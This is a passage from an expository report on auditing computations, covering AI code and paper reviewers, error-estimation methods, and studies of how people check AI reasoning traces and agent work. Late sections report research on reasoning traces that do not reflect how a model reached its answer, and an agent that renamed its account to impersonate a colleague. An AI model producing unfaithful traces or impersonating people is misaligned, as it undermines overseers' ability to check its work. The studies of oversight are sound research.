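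The benchmark does not test whether models can find errors, and its material was deliberately selected from work on which AI models had failed. But an inspector who overlooks a hidden row cannot check it, and a model's written answer may not show that the model overlooked one.

### Models that review code and research papers

AI has made the shortage of readers worse. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 software developers, in which review time per proposed code change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A common response is to have a second AI model review the code.

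Shen and colleagues tested how well this works with three versions of Anthropic's Claude 5.5. Each version reviewed the same 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mainly because they failed stronger tests. The Claude reviewers could read the whole program and write their own tests.

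| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected, low effort | Wrong changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes. These errors were harder to catch than average because those that ordinary tests could catch had already been removed. Some of the misses may also have been reasonable, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request that the code was meant to satisfy may not have required what the stronger test checked. A reader can't be expected to enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down, as with the benefits missing from the wall sheet.

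False alarms were fairly rare, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes, or 9%. If one in six changes is wrong, a reviewer that rejects 55% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones would reduce the share of wrong changes among those it accepts from 17% to about 9%. The reviews by Opus cost about nine cents each in model fees, so a company could easily afford several per change. The value of several reviews depends on how much they differ from one another.

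*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people as reviewers of scientific papers. Three AI models reviewed the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, which human referees had already reviewed. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether they were correct, important and supported by evidence.

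The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the models' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human referee for each paper. But the models' correct criticisms were more often important. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the best referee. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

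Nobody knows how many faults the 82 papers contained, so these figures measure the quality of the criticisms rather than the share of faults found. The comparison was also uneven, because each AI review could list at most five points, which probably raised the average quality, while referees wrote as many as they liked.

Both studies tested an AI reviewer working alone. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper written by an AI system and gave people an AI assistant to help check it. The assistant could search the record of how the system had done the research and rerun its analyses. Participants who had it reported findings that matched the planted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and its code. This effect is much larger than any checklist or reading technique has produced, although the researchers were testing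 their own system. A ratio can also be large because people without help find very little, and the assistant may be better at finding errors planted in the record than errors that arose during the research.

### Two flaws in PHP

In October 2026, the developers of PHP issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that about 70% of websites use, and anyone can read its source code. Used together, the flaws let an attacker run commands on a website's server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date.

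At least one of the flaws had apparently been in the code for about ten years, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026), a short news report that cites researchers at the security company Wiz, who had helped to disclose the flaws. If this is right, a critical error remained for a decade in one of the world's most widely used programs while its source code was open to inspection.

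People knew about one of the two flaws before an AI model read the code. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the flaw's history goes back to an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's developers did not fix it then. They disagreed about which repair would do the least damage to existing software, few of them knew that part of the code, and nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a repair stopped and restarted for months. Both flaws drew serious attention only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026.

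The delay with that flaw came after it was detected. The flaw resembles a Cassandra error, which is hard to prove even after somebody has pointed it out. According to Cross, the Wiz researchers said that AI models had made it much easier to turn the old flaw into a working attack. A working attack settles most arguments about whether an error matters, so AI may have helped as much by proving the error as by finding it.

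The case shows that AI readers can find serious errors in code that has been public for years. It doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar flaws the same audits missed.

### When readers miss the same errors

A reader's own detection rate is a poor guide to what that reader would add to a team, because a second reader helps only by finding errors the first one missed. Two readers who each find 60% of the errors will together find 60% if they miss the same ones, 84% if they miss errors independently, and 100% if each finds everything the other misses.

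All of the models missed the same two errors in Thorne's triangle formulas, so pooling their findings would not have caught either one. The results of Kim and colleagues also suggest that AI models resemble one another. When they paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with 3% for two human referees. This difference is somewhat exaggerated because the AI reviews were about half as long, and pairs drawn from two short lists of major points match more often. Allowing for length, a criticism in one AI review had roughly 0.9 counterparts in another, about three times the 0.3 for human referees.

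One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human referee had made, about as many as a second human referee did. By the pooling formula, three independent reviewers with that rate would raise 61%. The three AI reviewers together raised 46%, about what the formula predicts for two. Some of the shortfall may arise because some points are harder to find than others, as with Panko's students, and not because the models are similar.

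Models from different companies can still complement each other. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by wrong signs and GPT-5.2 corrected 20%, but GPT-5.2 did better on double counting, at 57% against 40%. Using the better of the two models for each kind of error would have raised the average across the ten kinds from 46% to 51%. Pooling their corrections might have raised it further, if someone could tell which were right.

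People and models are most likely to miss the same error when neither has the information needed to notice it, as with the benefits missing from the wall bid. Adding readers of either kind does not solve that problem, but giving them the instructions might.

Where the information is available, the evidence favours mixed teams. Replacing one human referee with one AI reviewer hardly increased how much the panel's reviews repeated one another. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside people rather than replace them, and their figures support this. An auditor who already has one AI reading is likely to gain more from adding a person than from running the same model again.

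### What people do after a tool has passed the work

All of these calculations assume that people read as carefully after a tool has checked the work as they would without it. Aurigemma and Panko cite a 2005 study that casts doubt on this assumption. In it, Galletta and colleagues found that students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatically than students without one, because they often accepted its bad advice.

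A tool's benefit disappears if it makes the reader careless enough. Suppose a reader would find 60% of the errors alone, and a tool finds a share *t*. Together they do better than the reader alone only if the reader finds more than (0.6 − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of the errors the tool missed. If the tool finds 30%, the break-even point is 43%, so the reader can relax a good deal before the tool does harm. If it finds 5%, as the flagging software did on natural errors, the break-even point is 58%, so a reader who becomes even slightly less careful because the software found nothing will do worse than one who never ran it.

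The errors that a tool misses are probably harder than average, too. In the first mix that fits Panko's experiment, half the errors are easy and half are hard. A tool that found all the easy errors would look very good, with a detection rate of 50%. A fully attentive reader, who finds 31% of the hard errors, would then bring the total to only 66%, barely above the 63% that the same reader finds alone. If the reader saw the tool's long list of finds and stopped checking, the total would fall to 50%.

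A passing result can also be wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested AI agents on building financial models, describes workbooks with built-in checks and a summary cell that shows whether they all passed. The summary counted failed checks but skipped any row where the check produced an error value, so it could display "OK" even though checks had failed. The researchers consider this false "OK" worse for a client than no feedback.

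As a simple precaution, people can read the model and write down what they find before they see the software's results. This takes longer than starting with the software, as the auditors of the 50 workbooks did. A team could compromise by running the software first for routine problems, such as broken references and numbers stored as text, while giving one person the specification and a blank list of what the model should contain.

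## Estimating what the audit missed

Anyone who relies on audited work needs to know how many errors the audit missed, which is hard to judge from the number it found. Thirty errors could be nearly all of those in a workbook that two people read carefully, or a third of those in a worse workbook that they skimmed.

Some software companies compare the number of errors found in an inspection with the number found in past ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains why this can mislead. The number depends on the quality of the document as well as the inspection, so a company may reinspect a good document because it had few errors to find, and pass a bad one that nobody read carefully. If the company sets a minimum number of errors per page, inspectors may also be tempted to stop when they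 reach it.

Asking inspectors how much they missed is more useful than their overconfidence suggests. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated what share of the errors they had found. The median error in their estimates was zero, but this only means that they guessed too high about as often as too low, and any one estimate could be far off. Many companies never ask for such estimates. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything.

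Auditors can better estimate what they missed by planting errors, comparing different readers' lists of errors, sampling at random, or combining a clean result with what they believed beforehand.

### Planting errors

In 1972, Mills proposed estimating the number of errors in a program by planting some extra ones. Suppose somebody plants 20 errors in a copy of a workbook, and readers find 12 of them (60%) along with 30 natural errors. If the readers also found 60% of the natural errors, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, and 20 are left. In general, if readers find *s* of *S* planted errors and *n* natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is *n* × *S* / *s*.

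Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Readers with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81% could plausibly find 12 out of 20, so there could be between 37 and 83 natural errors. If readers found 60 out of 100 planted errors, that range would narrow to between 43 and 60, but planting 100 believable errors is a lot of work.

The estimate is too low when planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a workbook has 100 natural errors, with the same mix of planning and execution errors as the student income statements that Aurigemma and Panko used. At their students' detection rates, readers would find about 51. If all the planted errors were execution errors, readers would find 69% of those, and the formula would give 74 natural errors in total, with 23 left instead of the actual 49.

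This has been a problem in practice. Aurigemma and Panko cite a 1998 paper by Malaiya and Denton as reporting that seeding had worked for estimating how many easy errors remained in software, but not how many difficult ones. Auditors can reduce the bias by planting several kinds of error and making a separate estimate for each. For example, they could plant an omission by deleting a cost that the instructions require. Errors found in earlier audits of similar workbooks are realistic ones to plant, but they won't include the kinds that are hardest to find, because those audits would have missed them. Auditing games, which extend seeding to AI models, also depend on how realistic the planted fault is.

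### Comparing two readers' lists

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of animals in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch is marked. In 1973, Basin applied this method to software by treating the errors one tester found as the marked animals and having a second tester search the same program.

Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and another, working separately, finds 24, with 18 errors on both lists. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second reader found 60% of all the errors, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 36 different errors, so neither reader found the other four. If the lists have *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*.

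The formula divides by zero if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version, (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) / (*c* + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 39.8 in the example. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of reader skill and error difficulty. Of the estimators they tried, Chapman's was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection, and it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

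Both versions assume that all errors are equally easy to find. If some are easier, both readers will tend to find those, and the large overlap will make them underestimate how many errors are left. One mix that fitted Panko's experiment with groups of three had equal numbers of easy errors, which 95% of people find, and hard ones, which 31% find. With 100 errors in that mix, each reader would find 63 on average, with about 50 in common. The formula would estimate the total as 63 × 63 / 50, or about 79. Together the readers would have found 76, so they would conclude that three were left, when there were actually 24.

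The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose that half of 100 errors are wrong formulas and half are omissions. One reader checks formulas, finding 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the omissions, while the other works from the specification and does the reverse. Each finds 50 errors, but only nine are on both lists, so the estimated total is 278. That implies the readers missed 187 errors, when they missed only nine. Giving readers different tasks helps find more errors, but it makes their overlap useless for this estimate unless the auditors calculate it separately for each kind of error.

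### How the estimates did on real documents

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on data from experiments in which NASA software professionals had read requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known errors, which people had made while writing it or discovered later in development. Six to eight people had read each document alone. From these readers, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six and compared each team's estimate with the true number of errors.

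For the three estimators whose results varied least, the median estimate of the total number of errors was 36% to 52% too low with two readers and 28% to 34% too low with three. The number of errors missed is underestimated by a much larger percentage. If a document has 50 errors and two readers find 30, an estimate of 32 is 36% too low, but it implies that they missed two errors instead of 20. Other estimators were closer on average but sometimes produced extreme estimates, including one that was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% too large to be practical, and concluded that none of the methods was good enough with fewer than four readers.

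For four or more experienced readers, they recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different errors that *k* readers found and adds (*k* − 1) / *k* times the number that only one reader found, because if many errors are on only one reader's list, there are probably others on none. In the mix of easy and hard errors above, four readers would find about 89 of the 100 errors, 20 of them by only one reader, and the jackknife would give 104. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended this estimator, but that practical experience with it was lacking.

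When Briand and colleagues scaled up estimates from two or three readers to correct for the usual shortfall, the new figures were too high for documents where the original estimate had been about right, and still too low where it had been worst. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction that used experience to sort errors into groups before estimating. But their readers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in ordinary text, so this is weak evidence for software or spreadsheets.

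An auditor with two readers should therefore treat the estimate as a probable minimum if both readers had the same task. The auditor has good reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, but shouldn't stop just because it is low.

### A random sample with no errors

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random steps of a long computation and finds no errors. If the error rate is *e* and the auditor misses nothing, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)^300, which is 5% when *e* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For a clean sample of *n* steps, this upper limit is roughly 3 / *n*.

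If readers find only a share *d* of the errors, the limit rises to 3 / (*d* × *n*). At a detection rate of 60%, the limit after 300 clean steps is about 1.7%, and the auditor would need 500 clean steps to bring it down to 1%. In a workbook with 2,000 unique formulas, 1.7% would be about 33 errors, so a clean sample of 300 is far from showing that the workbook is right.

The calculation requires auditors to choose individual steps at random. Errors cluster, so reading a few whole modules can miss them, though auditors may prefer to work that way because formulas are easier to understand in context. In the NYNEX workbook, which had 45 errors, 14 of the 19 modules had no known errors. An auditor who picked three modules at random would have had a 38% chance of picking only from those 14.

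A sample of steps also cannot include a missing step. To bound the number of omissions, an auditor has to sample requirements at random from the specification and look for each one in the computation.

### What a clean audit leaves

An auditor may want to know whether a computation has one particular serious fault, such as a formula that reverses a decision. The chance that the fault is present after a clean audit depends on how likely it was before the audit.

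If 50 of 100 computations have the fault and readers detect it 60% of the time, they find it in 30 computations and miss it in 20. If they raise no false alarms, the 50 sound computations also get clean reports. The fault is then present in 20 of the 70 computations with clean reports, or 29%. Without false alarms, if the chance of the fault was *q* before the audit and the detection rate is *d*, the chance after a clean report is *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*).

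A second, independent round would find the fault in 12 of the 20 faulty computations that the first round missed. Eight of the 58 computations with two clean reports (14%) would still have the fault.

Two rounds with the same blind spots achieve much less. Suppose 15 of the 50 faulty computations have a kind of fault that none of these readers can see. To find 60% of the faults overall, the readers must find 30 of the other 35. The first round still misses 20 faults, but the second finds only about four of them, so a computation with two clean reports has a 24% chance of being faulty. Further rounds could not bring that chance below 23%.

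| Chance of the fault beforehand | After one clean round | After two independent clean rounds | After two clean rounds with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| 90% | 78% | 59% | 74% |

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two rounds of the same method find fewer faults on average than they would if their misses were independent, unless all faults are equally hard for that method to find. A fault missed in the first round is more likely to be a hard one, so the second round is more likely to miss it too.

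Two different methods can miss fewer faults together than they would if their misses were independent, provided one is strong where the other is weak. If a second method found the fault in 16 of the 20 computations where the first had missed it, only 7% of the computations with two clean reports would still contain the fault. Littlewood and colleagues therefore favour using several different methods over repeating one.

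The chance that an error was present before the audit is often a guess, but past audits can inform it. In the study of 25 workbooks, four (16%) had an error that changed a number by more than 100%. If a similar workbook had the same chance of containing one such error, and readers would find it 60% of the time, a clean report would lower the chance from 16% to 7%. The calculation must use the detection rate for the type of error in question. If readers find only 10% of omissions, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious omission only from 50% to 47%.

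### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Planted errors can also measure how well inspectors do in their ordinary work. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds an image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. The system uses the planted images to score each screener. Screeners also see threats more often, which should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

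In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Before scores got close to the maximum, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average.

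They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a test. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images, so a screener who spots 90% of planted images would probably catch less than 90% of real weapons.

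One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 planted images from an airport. In about one image in six, the item was at an unnatural angle, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so fake-looking images inflate the scores only a little.

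Familiarity with the images could matter more. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, while the airport replaced as little as 10% of its images a year. It is unclear from the data whether the screeners got better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the images. Planted images can also do harm if screeners assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item.

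A testing programme is useful only if its results are collected and reported honestly. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) incomplete results from planted images every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the agency had not analysed nationally the results it did receive. The TSA also ran its own covert tests, but an independent contractor's checks indicated that these overstated how well screeners did, according to GAO. Screeners did much worse in undercover tests by government investigators from outside the TSA, failing about 80% of one set and 95% of a similar set two years earlier, according to Fortune (2017). Those tests may have been unusually hard, but the people responsible for a score should not be the only ones who plant the tests for it.

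An audit firm could copy the airports by planting errors in some of the workbooks its inspectors review. At five errors per workbook, an inspector would need to review 20 workbooks to cover 100 planted errors. The firm would have to change the errors regularly, keep a list of them and remove every one before the client used the workbook.

### What an audit report should state

The client needs enough information to make these estimates independently. Here is what two auditors might report about a workbook with 1,200 unique formulas.

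| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Both auditors read every unique formula and compared the workbook with the loan contract. Neither checked the input data against its sources. |
| Hours | 12 hours of reading each, in two-hour sessions |
| Planted errors that either auditor found | 9 of 10 wrong references; 3 of 10 omissions |
| Natural errors that either auditor found | 30 wrong references; 6 omissions |
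| Overlap | One auditor found 30 natural errors and the other 24, with 18 in common |

The auditors' hours work out to 100 formulas an hour, a reasonable pace. If each auditor had spent only two hours, they would have had six seconds per formula, and the client could have discounted their claim to have read everything.

The overlap alone gives an estimate of four remaining errors, but the planted errors give an estimate of about 17, of which 14 are omissions. At a detection rate of 90%, the 30 wrong references found imply about 33 in total, and at 30%, the six omissions found imply 20. The overlap gives a lower figure because both auditors were bad at finding omissions. Ten planted omissions are too few to measure a detection rate well, so the true number of omissions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 90. Even so, another reading of the formulas would probably find little, and somebody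 should go through the contract clause by clause and look for each requirement in the workbook.

Auditors should also report how serious each error was. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be very good at finding small faults and poor at finding the large ones that cause most failures. If the auditors found 90% of the planted references but every planted reference was worth a few dollars, the client still doesn't know how likely the auditors were to notice one worth millions.

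## Auditing the reasoning and the work of AI agents

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people check the work of AI systems. They have tested people on short reasoning traces, small programs written by AI agents, and logs of agents searching the web.

### How often readers notice a flaw in a trace

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant*, planted errors in reasoning traces about 400 moral scenarios. Each scenario was a picture with a short text, and the trace explained an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers checked the traces for errors, then left some unchanged and edited each of the others so that it omitted an important premise or step, contradicted itself, or mentioned something not in the picture or text. Then 800 online workers each read one trace and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or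 logical error.

| Trace | Readers who said it had an error | Readers who probably noticed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |

The figures in the last column are roughly corrected for false alarms, assuming that readers who missed the planted error still answered "yes" as often as readers of the error-free traces did. Even these figures may be a little high, because readers didn't have to say what the error was.

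Readers noticed contradictions and inventions about as often as inspectors find errors in spreadsheets, and they noticed omissions less than half as often. They may have accepted some omissions because the missing premise seemed too obvious to state, since people normally leave such premises out when they talk. But omissions were also the most common error in unedited traces from six AI models, so an average over the three kinds of error would overstate how well people notice errors in real traces.

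Wording also affected how often readers reported an error: 40.5% said a trace had one when it used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". These averages seem to include traces without errors, since the rates for the three kinds of error average 58%. Part of the difference may therefore be that readers raised fewer false alarms when the wording was confident.

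Readers who missed an error agreed with the model's verdict almost as much as readers of error-free traces did, while those who reported one agreed less. People may read less carefully when they like the conclusion, or noticing an error may make them less willing to accept the conclusion. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the researchers asked about errors before asking about agreement.

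Park and colleagues also gave the traces to AI models, and omissions were again the hardest errors to detect. A prompt that named the kinds of error to look for raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. The researchers did not try this with people, though a similar hint seemed to help in the spreadsheet experiments.

These traces were short, whereas *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) focused on traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. The researchers first asked nine experienced users to look for errors in an example and describe what made it hard. Several found the example too long and repetitive. Four could not follow the argument from premises to conclusions because the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to change something. To check a claim, people mostly had web search and their own knowledge.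 They also started in different places, one with the model's plan and another with its key assumptions. The survey doesn't give a detection rate, but it does identify self-correction as an obstacle that spreadsheets mostly don't present.

A trace for the wall bid might contain a brick cost of $720, a correction to $480 twenty lines later because the first figure used the price of lava rock, and then a total that still includes the $720. In the spreadsheet, B8 holds one formula at a time, and the formula in B9 names the cell it uses. With a trace, the reader has to remember which version is current and work out which one each later step used.

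### When the trace is not the computation

An AI model, unlike Excel, may have computed its answer before it writes the steps that seem to lead there. An auditor could then correct an error in those steps that had no effect on the answer, or approve a sound argument that the model never used. Researchers call the written steps, or trace, faithful if they reflect how the model reached its answer.

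Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure whether a model's reasoning trace states the answer at the point when the model commits to it. They tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this estimate passed 30%, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures matched at 62% of steps on average. Of the mismatches the researchers flagged, 58% were steps where the estimate hardly moved, which suggests that the model kept writing after it had settled on an answer.

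Li and colleagues tested whether the model needed those steps by cutting traces short and having it answer from what was left. Across 2,088 cases, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at a step where the answer had apparently settled than when they cut at a random step of the same trace. If the model had still needed the remaining reasoning, cutting there should not have helped.

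That comparison has a weakness, because a random cut will sometimes fall before the model has worked out the answer, which would make the other cut look good. In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced the text of the apparently unnecessary steps, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

The results may not carry over to the leading models, since all nine models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results also varied widely, with the model's commitment and its text agreeing at 4% of steps for one model on a set of planning problems and at 92% for another on general knowledge. The estimate tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it reveals little about a model that settles early on a wrong one, which is the case an auditor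 would most like to catch.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the trace is a proof or a calculation, a reader who checks every step can accept the conclusion no matter how the model arrived at it, and can audit the trace much like a spreadsheet. If the auditor wants to know why the model gave its answer, for instance whether it meant to mislead someone, a sound argument proves little, because the trace is only evidence about the computation. Park and colleagues measured how well people judge an argument, so their detection rates do not show how well anyone could tell from the argument what the model had done.

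### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Checking the code that an agent produces avoids this problem, because a program runs as written no matter how the agent came to write it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people checked such code. Most rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, in two rounds of three.

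The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round, its first version was correct for one task. For another, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. For the third, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

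In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 75% for the refunds and only 8% for the hardest task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, as it does in the spreadsheet experiments. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

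Dissanayake and colleagues went through the recordings to see where people's checking broke down.

| What participants did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
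| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without any checking aimed at the requirements.)

Hardly anyone trusted the agent without checking its work. The most common reason for missing a defect was checking too generally, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases the defect was visible in the output, but the participant did not realise what it meant. A log showing that somebody ran tests is therefore weak evidence of a good review, much like a record of which spreadsheet cells an inspector selected.

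Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Time spent was much more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so making everyone spend 11 minutes would probably not bring the same improvement. But a second look is reasonable when a reviewer approves a change far faster than usual.

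In the second round, after participants had seen how their first three programs did, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is still encouraging because an employer can easily tell reviewers what they missed.

The study also has a result that is easy to overrate. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). This looks as if a visible failure makes people vigilant and a single success makes them relax again. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round fixed 39%. If the extra vigilance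 had merely worn off, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, so the drop to 9% was probably in large part chance. (The counts also seem to be off by one, since the paper's overall rate implies 14 fixes after a visible failure and these add up to 13.)

Real reviewers might do worse or better than these participants. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would get more checking. The tasks were tiny compared with the work agents now produce.

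### What a better display did for people checking an agent

Many agents do tasks, such as finding a price or comparing products, that give the user an answer and a log but no program to test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft, of how people check such answers. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company. The agent could use a web browser and run code.

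In the first study, people either watched the agent work or came back to its work later, and they could read its full log with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only half of the people noticed. People found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

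The second study tried three summaries of the log: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain the differences. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried out one of them badly.

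In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
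| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. They found errors faster with the new display, but were also more confident about the ones they missed.

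The estimates of speed and confidence are very uncertain because so few people took part. The increase in confidence is easy to explain, though, because the display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. The researchers prepared these lists by hand, and software-generated lists might contain further errors.

More detail can affect AI reviewers differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers given more elaborate traces rejected more correct work but did not miss more errors.

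The raw log often contains what a reader would need to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In an example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

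Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 88 failed runs, and in 37 of them it placed the fault earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. This suggests reading the start of a log carefully, because a reader who begins at the failure may blame a later step. But the model's input included the fact that every run had failed, and contrary evidence is much easier to recognise with that information than in a log that may be sound.

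### Reviewing twice as much code

All of these studies gave people time to check, but at work reviewers may have far more to read than before. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, output, measured as accepted code changes per developer per month, had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of proposed changes as written by AI.

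Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. But neither the share of changes that developers later reverted nor the rate of fixes after acceptance rose.

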